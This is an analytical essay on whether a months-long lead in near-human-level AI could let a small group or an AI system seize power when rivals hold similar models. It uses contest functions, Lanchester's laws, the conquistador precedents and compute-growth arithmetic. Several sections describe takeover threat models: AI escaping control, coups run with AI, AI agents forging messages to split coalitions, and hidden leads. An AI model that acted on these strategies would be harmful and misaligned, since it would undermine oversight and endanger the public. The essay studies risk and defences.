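# Whether a lead in near-human-level AI is decisive when rivals hold similar systems

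## The question, and what counts as a decisive lead

At any given time, one AI company has the best model, and its competitors expect to match it some months later. AI safety researchers have long asked whether such a lead could let a small group, a company or a state seize power and keep it. Much of the answer depends on how capable everyone else's AI systems are during that lead.

Suppose that a dozen executives and officials control an AI system six months ahead of any other, and that they try to take over their own country. The system is about as good as a skilled professional at planning, programming, legal work and persuasion, and it works faster. The army opposing them uses slightly older models to run its logistics and guard its networks, and court clerks use them to go through filings. Competing firms have systems nearly as good as the conspirators' and good reason to lend them to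 the government. It is not obvious how much the six-month lead would help the conspirators.

Some people who think a modest lead can be decisive expect it to grow. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. One of them, which it calls the "dominance doctrine", holds that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over all others. On this view, AI takes over AI research, progress compounds, and a small gap becomes one that nobody can close. The paper quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because months might separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. Others think a modest lead could be decisive even without superhuman AI. In a 2026 discussion on the EA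 Forum, Reistad argued that stable totalitarianism rests on mass surveillance, autonomous weapons and AI-assisted internal security, all of which need weaker AI than human extinction through misalignment would.

The opposing answer is that when rivals have similar systems, only a superhuman lead is decisive. The opponents' AI can probably anticipate any plan the conspirators' AI can devise, and the opponents start with control of the army. A commenter under *The Problem*, an introduction to AI risk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expressed the underlying intuition that if systems about as good as humans at broad skills exist for several years before wildly superhuman ones, the superhuman ones arrive in a very different world.

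Aschenbrenner's view is closer to the parity view than it appears. In his scenario, the leader has superhuman AI and its rivals do not by the time it strikes, so the disagreement is about whether parity lasts. Reistad's claim directly contradicts the parity view.

The answer determines when the danger begins and whom to watch. If a modest lead is enough to be decisive, any developer briefly ahead could pose the danger as soon as AI can do skilled professional work. Otherwise, the danger begins only when someone has a superhuman system that rivals lack.

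### What the lead has to be enough for

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to mean technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) had already described the end state he had in mind, a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the highest level can prevent any threat to its supremacy and exert effective control over the major features of its domain.

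Because world domination is hard to test for, Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes a criterion that is easier to check. An actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it can, on its own, stop all others from developing stronger technology than it has while continuing its own development, and if it plausibly has the political will to do so. Pimpale's example is a bioweapon that kills 99 per cent of humanity and spares a chosen few. A terrorist group might accept those deaths but a democratic government would not, so the same weapon could give the group, but not the government, a decisive advantage.

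The early Cold War tests both halves of the definition. For some years only the United States had atomic bombs and the means to deliver them, and several senior officers wanted a preventive war. Pimpale recounts that Eisenhower recoiled from the expected death toll. It is less clear whether an attack would have worked. In *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, one participant thought the American monopoly might have been enough to dominate the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a great deal of territory, much of its army and most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it. Grace added that even if the country could have dominated the world that way, any small group inside it would have found that hard to do, which matters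 more for power grabs.

Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on when it is held. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The same holds in AI over much shorter periods. A model that could overwhelm the defences of 2020 may face defenders with similar models a few years later.

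Most power grabs would aim at less than control of the world, and the lead they need depends on the aim. Winning a single contest, such as breaking into one network or fighting over one court ruling, requires an edge only for as long as the contest lasts. Taking over a state requires a series of such wins, against opponents who learn what is happening after the first. Even so, the force needed may be small. Davidson points out in *AI-enabled coups* that a few battalions have been enough in the past, when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

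Dominating the world is a higher bar. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a guide for people choosing careers, notes that no single institution today makes all the important decisions, so someone who captures one may still be far from controlling the world. By its figures, no country earns more than about a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1 per cent. Davidson thinks the best route to ruling the world might be to stage a coup in the leading AI country first and expand from there.

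Estimates discussed in Grace's reading group show how widely the standards for a decisive lead differ. One was that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need about a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of total output, and that a 1,000-fold rise, to $1 trillion, would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Another participant objected that nobody needs to outproduce the whole economy, because controlling a well-chosen part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough. The objection is fair, but those armies are also the part best able to resist. Christiano concluded that very fast changes in capability could produce a decisive advantage, especially if they took the world by surprise. Without such changes,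 he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

An actor may need a smaller advantage to cause destruction than to take control. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, introduced the term "major strategic advantage" for a level of advantage sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. Sotala was writing about AI systems that turn on their makers, and argued that when such a system would act depends on its goals and assets. This is also true of people, since a group that only wants to cripple a government can act with a far smaller advantage than one that wants to govern afterwards.

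These distinctions explain how Hadshar, who wrote the 80,000 Hours guide, can hold two views that look opposed. Replying to comments on the guide in *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar told one reader that dangerous levels of power concentration might not require superintelligence, and told another that if lots of people have similarly powerful AI, there is no evident reason why one country would dominate. These can both be true because the first is about a dangerous amount of power and the second is about dominating the world.

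### Five kinds of lead

A lead can be measured in time, as how long the follower needs to reach what the leader has now, or in quality, as how much better the leader's system is. The lead in quality that six months gives depends on the pace of progress. Suppose, as a simplification, that a single number measures how useful a system is. If that number doubles every year, a six-month lead makes the leader's system about 1.4 times as useful as the follower's. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes it 64 times as useful. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made the general point in an interview with 80,000 Hours that exponential growth preserves existing ratios of power, whereas a small lead widens when growth is faster than exponential.

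Two sides can also have the same model but run different numbers of copies. Running copies takes computing power, so the side with more chips has this lead. A side with a million copies has close to a hundredfold advantage over a side with ten thousand on work that divides into separate pieces, such as searching millions of lines of code for security flaws. Extra copies help much less with a problem whose steps must be done in order.

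Speed matters there. If a plan takes fifty hours of reasoning, a system that runs ten times faster finishes it in five, perhaps before a court sits the next morning. But the slowest part of the process limits the gain, and a fast AI that has to wait for a judge or a general to approve each step loses most of its advantage. This could favour the dozen conspirators, since they have fewer people to consult.

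A lead in access is the easiest to overlook because it can exist even when developers have equally capable systems. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos from general release because of its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it let selected organisations, including Apple and JPMorgan Chase, use the model for defence. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* (2026) argues that the head start for defenders was welcome, but that it left one private company to decide who could protect themselves. The lead was short. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the company launched a model of the same class for general use on June 9, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. A gap in access can also open inside a single organisation. Davidson worries that a chief executive or a government official could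 demand sole use of the newest system on grounds of security or productivity, in which case parity between companies would not help the courts.

Access to similar systems does not guarantee that rivals will use them, either. In a comment under *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of AI catastrophe since the early 2000s, asked those who expect defensive AI to stay ahead where to find an AI that could talk people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody had built one beforehand. One missing product is weak evidence about armies and courts, but it shows that rivals whose models are equal on paper can still differ in strength.

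### AI in December 2026

The strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and are close in capability. The leading laboratories also have stronger unreleased models, so comparing public models can mislead outsiders about who is ahead. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind.

The best AI models can now work as agents, using software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves, and they often finish programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more. The length of task that AI could complete rose from 30 seconds in March 2023 to 15 minutes in February 2025, according to measurements by the research organisation METR that Amadori and colleagues cite.

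"Near-human-level" is a loose label for such systems, since they surpass the best human experts at some tasks, including parts of mathematics, and fail at others that a competent office worker could do. *Alignment is not all you need* describes a similar mix in an AI that can do what most remote workers can, and is superhuman in many domains and about human-level in almost all the economically relevant ones. It also predicts that first movers with such AI could gain permanent military, economic or political dominance, but this is in doubt if rivals have similar systems.

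### The argument from parity

Those who doubt that claim sometimes draw a further conclusion about alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what its developers or operators intend. The whole argument takes three lines:

1. If the main rivals have AI of roughly similar quality, a small lead is not decisive.
2. So a group that succeeds in seizing power must have a superhuman lead.
3. So it must also have alignment that holds for superhuman AI.

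Much depends on the opening "if", and Pimpale gives a reason to expect the condition to hold. Early writers imagined an AI that went from human level to far beyond it within hours or weeks, which would leave every rival behind. If present methods continue, the same progress would take months to years, and several projects could make it at the same time.

The last line depends on the situation of the people attempting the takeover, who need their AI to do the work and then hand them the result. A commenter under Davidson's post noted that they could not easily have humans watch over it, because most humans would oppose the plan. Oversight is even harder with a superhuman system, since people may be unable to judge whether its work is what they asked for. The dominance doctrine assumes that operators can keep superintelligence under control. According to Amadori and colleagues, this belief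 separates the doctrine from the view that such a system would escape control and destroy or permanently disempower humanity.

If all three lines of argument are sound, they set an upper limit on the risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 20 per cent chance that some group gains a superhuman lead, and a 30 per cent chance that such a group keeps control of its AI. The chance of a successful power grab then cannot exceed 6 per cent, and it is lower if some of those groups never try. If there is also a separate 5 per cent chance that somebody succeeds with a modest lead and near-human-level AI, the limit rises to 11 per cent, and nearly half of that does not depend on whether anyone can align a superhuman system.

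## How an edge in ability becomes a chance of winning

The 5 per cent chance of succeeding with a modest lead was invented. A better estimate requires a way to turn a difference in strength into a chance of victory. Economists' standard tool for this is the contest function. Gordon Tullock devised the best-known version to study lobbying, where several firms spend money to win a favour that only one of them will get. Hirshleifer (1989) pointed out in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* that the same idea covers battles, lawsuits, election campaigns and strikes.

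If the leader has strength a and its rival has strength b, the leader wins with probability

p = a^m / (a^m + b^m)

where the exponent m measures how strongly the contest rewards the stronger side. At m = 1 the contest works like a raffle in which each unit of strength buys one ticket. As m rises, being the stronger side counts for more.

Suppose the leader has a 20 per cent edge, so that a = 1.2 and b = 1. Its chance of winning is 1.2/2.2, or about 0.55, at m = 1, about 0.71 at m = 5, and about 0.97 at m = 20. To have a 90 per cent chance, the leader must be nine times as strong as its rival at m = 1, 1.55 times as strong at m = 5, and only 1.12 times as strong at m = 20. Two people who agree on the size of a lead can therefore disagree about whether it is decisive because they are assuming different values of m.

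The value of m depends largely on how much luck affects the outcome. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya identify four types of theoretical derivation for contest functions, all of which can produce the ratio formula. In one type, each side's performance is its strength multiplied by a random factor. When the random factors vary little, the stronger side nearly always performs better, and m is high.

Chess between computers leaves little to luck. A participant in Grace's reading group cited a match in which the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky, working with an older program rated at about 3050, lost by 3.5 to 0.5 to the best program of 2014, rated at 3290. The chess rating system, itself a contest function, predicts that a player with a 240-point advantage will score about 80 per cent of the points. But chess players start with equal pieces and can both see the whole board, whereas the dozen conspirators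 would start with far fewer resources than the government and would not know where all of the government's resources were.

Strength in the formula means everything a side brings to the contest, including its soldiers, money and legal authority. If AI supplies a tenth of each side's strength and the rest is equal, a 20 per cent better AI makes the leader only 2 per cent stronger. At m = 5, that raises its chance of winning from 0.50 to 0.52. The same lead in AI would raise it more if AI supplied most of each side's strength.

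Hirshleifer wanted to draw attention to a second formula, in which the outcome depends on the difference between the two strengths:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(k(b − a)))

Here k has the same role as m. Hirshleifer thought the ratio formula suits combat under near-ideal conditions, with a uniform battlefield, full information and weapons that stay effective throughout. The difference formula suits contests in which the loser has places to hide, information is poor, and the winner tires or loses focus. In those contests, a side that commits nothing can still keep something.

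The choice of formula matters if both sides are growing quickly. Under the difference formula with k = 0.04, a side with strength 120 beats a side with strength 100 about 69 per cent of the time. If both become ten times as strong, the ratio stays the same, but the difference rises from 20 to 200 and the leader wins more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Rapid AI progress would then make a constant percentage lead more and more decisive. This result assumes that the effect of luck doesn't grow as the two sides do, which seems doubtful, since larger operations also have more that can go wrong.

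Some evidence on the value of quality comes from a study by the military historian Trevor Dupuy, which Hirshleifer cites, of battles between Allied and German forces in the Second World War. Extra forces generally made the most difference when the two sides were close to equal in size. The effect peaked slightly to one side of equality, which Dupuy attributed to German units being more effective. Better units therefore shifted the odds a little at any given ratio of numbers, but Germany still lost the war to a coalition with far more troops and resources.

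### Several rivals against one leader

Suppose the leader faces two rivals, each with strength 1. If they combine, b = 2, and the leader's chance of winning falls to 0.375 at m = 1 and to 0.07 at m = 5. Tullock's formula also covers contests in which everyone fights for themselves, so we can compare separate rivals with combined ones. In those contests, each contestant's chance is its strength raised to the power m, divided by the sum of all contestants' strengths, each raised to the power m.

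| The leader (strength 1.2) against | m = 1 | m = 5 | m = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| one rival of strength 1 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| two such rivals fighting separately | 0.375 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| two such rivals combined | 0.375 | 0.07 | 0.00004 |

At m = 1, a leader with a 20 per cent edge has the same chance of winning whether or not its two rivals combine. At m = 5, it wins more often than not if they stay separate, but loses 93 per cent of the time if they combine. The conditions that make a modest lead valuable against one opponent also give a coalition a large advantage over the leader. The argument that a 20 per cent edge is decisive because small differences in ability settle modern conflicts is therefore incomplete without an explanation of why the rivals would not combine.

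The table assumes that allies add their strengths perfectly, which real allies seldom do. They quarrel, duplicate work and withhold information. But two rivals can waste 40 per cent of their combined strength and still have the 1.2 they need to match the leader.

### Quality against numbers

A leader with a better model may have fewer copies of it. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how quality trades off against numbers in battle. He imagined two forces in which every unit can fire at any enemy unit. Each side loses units at a rate equal to the number of enemy units times their quality. If the sides have A and B units, with qualities q and r, then A shrinks at the rate rB and B at the rate qA. This means qA² and rB² fall at the same speed, so the side that starts with the larger of these values still has units left when the other has none.

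Under Lanchester's square law, a force's strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. Numbers count twice because extra units do more damage and also spread the enemy's fire across more targets. Suppose 100 units with a 20 per cent edge in quality fight 100 ordinary units. Their strengths are 12,000 and 10,000, and the better force wins with about 41 units left. But 110 ordinary units have a strength of 12,100, so 10 per cent more units are enough to cancel the edge.

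Under the law, a leader needs an even larger advantage in quality when its opponents combine. A force of 100 must have more than twice the quality of two equal forces of 100 to beat them one after the other, and more than four times their quality to beat them together. Hirshleifer notes that Lanchester's equations include no element of chance. The stronger side always wins, as it would in the ratio formula if m were infinite.

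Drone swarms come closest to Lanchester's assumptions. AI agents that attack and defend computer networks fit them less well, because an agent that loses an encounter can usually start again on the same chip. Where only a few units can fight at a time, strength is closer to quality multiplied by numbers, so a side needs 20 per cent more units to cancel a 20 per cent edge in quality. A side with twice as many copies can then match a model twice as good as its own, or four times as good under the square law.

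Speed has the same effect as quality in these formulas, because a unit that fires twice as fast does twice the damage without giving the enemy more targets. So a model that makes better decisions could still lose to one that makes slightly worse ones twice as fast. Neither speed nor numbers help with a task that the weaker model cannot do at all. If a security flaw is too subtle for one copy to recognise, a million copies may also miss it, so a lead in quality could matter more for such tasks than any number of chips.

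In *AI-enabled coups* (Forethought, April 2025), Davidson estimates that AI companies could probably run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system by 2030. The estimate assumes that AI will by then need about as much computation as a human brain does for the same work, and that each copy thinks at human speed. Estimates of the brain's computation run from 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second, a 10,000-fold range, which is why the estimated number of copies varies so much. Each copy could work all 8,760 hours of the year, against about 1,800 for an average American worker, so the copies would be equivalent to a workforce of between 5 million and 50 billion people.

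For comparison, about 20 million people work full-time in research and development worldwide. The low estimate is a quarter of that number and the high one is 2,500 times as large. A company could also run fewer copies at higher speed on the same chips. A system that thinks ten times as fast as a person and never stops does 30 working days of thinking in one day.

Davidson uses these figures to show how far an AI project could exceed today's human labour, but in a contest between rivals only the ratio between their workforces matters. If the conspirators control a billion copies and the government can hire a billion from another company, neither side has an advantage in numbers. The figures are more worrying when the conspirators have exclusive access, since their opponents may then have only human staff.

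### Contests in series and in bulk

So far the leader has had to win only one contest. Suppose instead that conspirators must get past five independent checks to take over a state, and that their edge gives them a 55 per cent chance at each. Their chance of clearing all five is 0.55^5, or about 5 per cent. With no edge it would be about 3 per cent, so the lead adds only two percentage points. Even a 71 per cent chance at each check would give them only an 18 per cent chance overall. To reach 90 per cent overall, they would need about 98 per cent at each check, which at m = 1 means being 47 times as strong as each opponent.

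The same edge helps the leader far more when it applies to many small contests and the leader needs to win only most of them. A side that wins each of 101 independent contests with probability 0.55 wins a majority of them about 84 per cent of the time, because the luck averages out. That is about the same chance as the leader would have in a single contest with m = 9. A company bidding for thousands of contracts is in this position, as is a campaign competing for votes in many districts. This suggests that a modest lead in AI is better suited to gaining wealth and influence gradually than to a coup, in which one failure can be fatal.

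Both results depend on the contests being independent. If all five checks rely on the same AI model, a trick that gets past one may get past the rest. In the extreme case, the conspirators effectively face a single check and succeed 55 per cent of the time. Davidson recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, and the arithmetic supports this. In the 101 small contests, a shared cause hurts the leader instead. If the same new law or scandal decides all of them, the leader's chance of winning most of them falls from 84 per cent back towards 55.

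The conspirators' chance of success also depends on whether they can try again. If they can fail once at each check without anyone noticing, their chance of clearing all five rises from 5 per cent to 32 per cent. If they can fail twice at each, it rises to 62 per cent. A defender who cannot make the checks harder can therefore still greatly reduce that chance by making sure that every failed attempt raises an alarm.

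### Barnett's objection

Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, thinks it unlikely that any single agent could take over while others of comparable power exist. He was criticising the idea that an AI system with its own goals could violently seize the world, but most of his argument applies equally to people who use AI. As evidence, he points to the distribution of wealth among individuals, power among nations and revenue among businesses. All of these are very unequal, but one party rarely holds more than about 80 per cent of the total.

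Barnett adds that an agent able to take over might still do better through trade, compromise and law, because war is wasteful and risky. If two sides fight over something worth 100, the fighting destroys 20 of it, and the leader wins 55 per cent of the time, then the leader can expect 44 and its rival 36. Both would do better under any peaceful division that gives the leader between 44 and 64. Barnett does not rule out a catastrophic takeover, because revolutions do happen, and puts the chance at perhaps 10 per cent over the next 50 years.

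Some critics questioned the comparisons, pointing out that one biological species does hold most of the power. Others replied that the losses from a war on Earth could look trivial to someone who expects to control everything that comes after it, and that law protects property only as long as the people with weapons respect it.

The comparison with nations and businesses is even weaker for power grabs within a country, because one government normally controls nearly all the organised armed force on its territory. A group that captures the government, or enough of its army, takes over this existing concentration of power without first having to outgrow every rival. Barnett's objection is stronger against someone who wants to rule the world, because no such concentration exists globally.

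### Three small forces that won

Some conquests in the early sixteenth century seem to contradict the objection. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) used them to argue that a small force with a modest advantage can sometimes take over a large region quickly. He was disputing the view that a newly built AI would need more strength than the rest of the world combined to take over.

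Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés took the emperor hostage in his own palace and ruled through him for a time. When the Spanish governor sent a force twice as large to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and absorbed the survivors. An uprising then drove the Spaniards out of the capital with heavy losses. By the final assault in May 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and, by Kokotajlo's figures, between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies.

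Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He ambushed the emperor at a meeting, captured him, and then governed through puppets and alliances with Inca generals. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, and by 1513 he had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean. His enemies knew about gunpowder and in several battles had more cannons than he did.

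Kokotajlo credits these victories to somewhat better technology and greater skill in strategy and diplomacy, which he thinks came from experience. Pizarro could learn from what Cortés had done, while the Incas had never dealt with anyone like Pizarro. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". Each victory brings in allies for the next battle, who can include defeated rivals, so the conqueror does not have to defeat everyone at once.

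The ratio formula shows how this could work. Suppose that a leader with strength 1.2 faces five factions with strength 1 each, and that m = 5. If all five oppose the leader, its chance of winning is less than one in a thousand. This rises to about 5 per cent with one faction on its side, 58 per cent with two and 98 per cent with three. Without the 20 per cent edge, the leader would still win 50 per cent of the time with two allies and 97 per cent with three. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the allies, and the edge helps mainly by giving them a reason to choose this leader over another.

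Historians also put great weight on the Spaniards' native allies. According to *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the conquest would have been impossible without native groups that saw a chance to overturn the existing order. The most important were the Tlaxcaltecs, who had kept their city-state out of the Aztec empire for decades. On this account, a large local war began in 1519, and a few hundred foreigners took part in it. Some historians think the Tlaxcaltecs directed the Spaniards as much as the Spaniards directed them. Kokotajlo answers that an AI, or people advised by one, could also work through human factions, and that what matters is who is in charge at the end.

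Barnett objected that disease had weakened the defenders in these cases. EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans*, a reference entry, lists the epidemic among the reasons Aztec resistance collapsed, and says North America's indigenous population eventually fell by up to 90 per cent. Barnett argued that a society that has lost so many people hardly functions as a society, and that an army whose commanders are dead is weaker than its remaining numbers suggest. Kokotajlo replied that smallpox also killed Cortés's allies, that even a 90 per cent loss would have left the Spaniards heavily outnumbered, and that Albuquerque succeeded without help from disease. After reading several histories of the conquests, Kokotajlo stood by his conclusion.

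They also disagree about what disease does to a country's ability to act together. If a country's strength falls in proportion to its population, Kokotajlo is right that the victories remain surprising. But if its strength collapses once the chain of command breaks, the American cases mostly show what a small force can do to a society that has already broken down. They would still be relevant to a power grab attempted during a war or a pandemic, but would be little evidence about one attempted against a functioning state.

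The size of the technological lead is also disputed. Kokotajlo calls it modest, noting that many Spaniards gave up their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was almost as good and more comfortable. Others think steel and horses gave the Spaniards an overwhelming advantage, since small groups of cavalry routed thousands of Inca soldiers who had never faced a charge. If so, the lead Cortés and Pizarro had was more like that of a superhuman AI. Albuquerque is the better precedent for rivals who are nearly equal, but he wanted ports and did not try to conquer the empires behind them. His ships were also better than his enemies', which helped him choose where to fight.

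Parity in AI would also remove the advantage in experience, which Kokotajlo thinks mattered most after technology. The Inca emperor walked into an ambush because nobody around him had seen Spaniards do this before. If a government has AI similar to the conspirators', that AI can draw on the history of every recorded coup to warn it against a suspicious meeting, though officials might ignore the warning. Kokotajlo thinks a takeover could succeed even if one AI is only slightly better than the others. His cases make this more plausible when the defenders are divided and inexperienced, but they are weak evidence about defenders who have good advice and follow it.

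### Joining the leader or opposing it

Cortés found allies because many peoples nearby hated the Aztecs more than they feared him. A party choosing between a leader and its rival will also consider which side is likely to win. Suppose again that the leader has strength 1.2, while its main rival and an undecided third party each have strength 1. At m = 5, the third party's side wins 98 per cent of the time if it joins the leader and 93 per cent of the time if it joins the rival. It will probably be on the winning side either way, so the terms each side offers will matter more to it than the leader's small edge in AI.

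The terms of an alliance depend on trust. A third party that joins the rival ends up with a partner of equal strength, while one that joins the leader may help remove the only other force that could later restrain the leader. The Spaniards broke treaties with their native allies after the war, although Tlaxcala kept a favoured status for some time. Conspirators find it especially hard to make credible promises because they are breaking the law and so cannot ask a court to enforce an agreement, whereas a sitting government can offer contracts and legal guarantees.

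AI could make potential allies even more cautious. A ruler has traditionally had to keep his supporters content because he needed them to run the army and the state, but Davidson warns that a coup leader could eventually replace even his closest allies with AI systems. Officers who foresee this have good reason to refuse even a generous offer. Those who do not foresee it, or who expect the coup to succeed anyway, may still join.

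Expectations can decide a coup before any fighting starts. If every regiment believes that the others will support the coup, each has a reason to support it too, and the belief becomes self-fulfilling. This is why plotters try to look as if they have already won. Kokotajlo similarly says that a conqueror has to offer a better focal point than rival claimants to the throne. A focal point is an obvious choice that people can converge on without agreeing on it beforehand.

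Rivals may also stay out of the fight because they have less at stake than the leader. Hirshleifer uses the difference formula to work through an example in which two sides have equal ability, but one values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first spends about 66 on the contest and the second spends nothing, which leaves the second with a 7 per cent share. Matching the first side's effort would be worse for the second, since it would spend 66 to get half of a prize worth 100 to it. A company or a foreign government might make the same calculation about a coup in another country, even if the bystanders together could easily stop it.

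Strong parties can even combine against a weak one. In 1900 several competing empires sent a joint force to China to put down the Boxer Rebellion, and their rivalry did not protect the Chinese. Similarly, parity among a few AI companies or major states might not protect everyone else if those companies or states agree to share the gains.

A leader can also try to stop a coalition from forming. A participant in Grace's reading group gave the example of the Italian mafia, which controls part of the police and destroys the connections that honest officers need to work together. AI agents could disrupt cooperation in similar ways by forging messages between allies or flooding an investigation with false leads. Defenders with comparable AI could check messages and trace forgeries, but they would first have to suspect an attack.

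### Leads that nobody knows about

Rivals will not combine against a lead they do not know about. Suppose the leader hides its 20 per cent edge, attacks one rival and then attacks the other before it can react. At m = 5, it wins both contests about 51 per cent of the time, assuming the first does not weaken it. If the rivals had known and combined, its chance would have been 7 per cent. Dividing the opposition matters more than having the better AI in this example, because even a group with no edge would win both contests 25 per cent of the time by fighting its rivals separately.

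In Grace's reading group, Paul Christiano described how a hidden lead could arise. The importance of different resources might change abruptly, so that a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources suddenly finds it holds 90 per cent of what matters. His example is AI research capacity. If the change came slowly, others would see it coming and compete for the resource or restrain its owner. Christiano thought that an abrupt, unexpected change was fairly unlikely, and that clearer communication and better decisions could make it much less likely.

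Christiano also thought that a company that dominated the economy was more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start stealing the world's resources. A leader that fears confiscation has a reason to hide how far ahead it is, even if it has no plans to seize power. Outsiders may then be unable to tell a cautious company from a dangerous one. Rules that require developers to share information about their models' abilities would help with either kind of company.

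However, secrecy makes it harder to recruit allies. Cortés gained support by winning battles that everyone could see, but conspirators who hide their best system cannot use it to persuade a general that they will win. Using it openly even once would reveal that they have it. A hidden lead therefore suits a plan that needs few helpers and ends quickly, such as an attempt to seize control of weapons that are already automated.

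Conspirators who compare their secret system with their rivals' public models will also tend to overestimate their lead. They might then attempt a coup that is unlikely to succeed but could still do a great deal of damage.

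## Whether a few months' lead grows or is copied away

AI researchers often measure progress in effective compute, which is the computing power that goes into a model, adjusted for better algorithms. An algorithm that gets the same result from half the chips doubles effective compute. If effective compute doubles every T months, a leader who is L months ahead has 2^(L/T) times as much as the follower. A three-month lead therefore gives the leader 1.4 times as much if the doubling time is six months, twice as much if it is three months, and eight times as much if it is one month.

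Eight times the effective compute need not make the leader eight times as strong. If it did, the leader's chance of winning against one follower would be 89 per cent under the ratio formula with m = 1. If strength grew only with the cube root of effective compute, the leader would be twice as strong and its chance would be 67 per cent. With a six-month doubling time and the same cube-root assumption, its chance would be 53 per cent.

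A follower three months behind on the same path will reach the leader's current position in three months, however wide the capability gap becomes. The leader benefits only if it does something lasting in that time or stops the follower from getting there. Three months is long enough for a coup that depends on a few days of confusion, but probably too short to build factories and fill them with robots.

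A lead can also look longer than it is. Suppose research runs twice as fast once AI reaches a certain level, and the leader reaches it three months before the follower. In those three months, the leader makes what used to be six months' progress. The follower's research then doubles in speed too, so it needs only three months to cover the same distance. The lead is still three months, though it would look like six to an observer who measured it at the old speed.

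The gap widens fastest when each doubling comes sooner than the last. In the table below, the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The leader and the follower both start at 1, the follower three months later.

| Months since the leader began | Leader's effective compute | Follower's effective compute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
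| 9 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 10.5 | 8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 11.25 | 16 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| 11.6 | 32 | 3.7 | 8.7 |

The ratio takes nine months to reach 2 and less than three more to pass 8. Taken literally, this pattern would fit infinitely many doublings into a year, so something has to slow the growth. The size of the leader's advantage depends on how soon the growth slows.

Aschenbrenner had this kind of progress in mind when he wrote that a lead of months could be decisive. His claim, in the chapter *the free world must prevail* of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, depends on a rapid intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The first superhuman systems might then be decisive by themselves, for example by disabling an older military through hacking.

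Elsewhere in the chapter he compares a lead of one to three years to the Gulf War. He estimates that the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition destroyed more than 3,000 of its tanks while losing 31. However, the coalition had already built its weapons and trained people to use them, while a leader with a new model has only designs at first.

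Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether a slight lead would be enough to dominate a rival, even with very advanced AI. In their example, a country with AI at capability level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. An intelligence explosion could take the leader up many levels before the follower advanced, but they argue that such speed also makes it more likely that nobody controls the result.

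### Kokotajlo's argument and its flaw

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a lead could be decisive without a sudden jump. He accepted, for the sake of argument, Paul Christiano's forecast that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, with many projects making progress at once. He still saw at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project would become able to take over the world.

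Kokotajlo's argument begins with military history. He thinks that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. He imagines the Germany of 1939 attacking the world of 1910, and notes that one warship of a new type could often have beaten an entire fleet of the old type. If a 30-year lead was enough at the industrial era's pace of progress, a 3-year lead should be enough at 10 times that pace, and a 0.3-year lead at 100 times.

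By the same conversion, a three-month lead equals 2.5 to 25 industrial years, which falls short of 30 even at the top of the range. In Kokotajlo's own scenario, the leader's advantage narrows from a year to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 industrial years. But at 10 to 100 times the industrial pace, six months equals 5 to 50. Six months would be enough only if progress ran at least 60 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution.

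The leader also has to stay ahead while progress speeds up, and Kokotajlo used a simple model to explain how it could. Each project can publish its discoveries or hoard them, and it can use its own hoard plus everything published. The project with the largest hoard has the most discoveries to use, so it pulls further ahead of the second-best project, even though the rest of the world combined discovers more.

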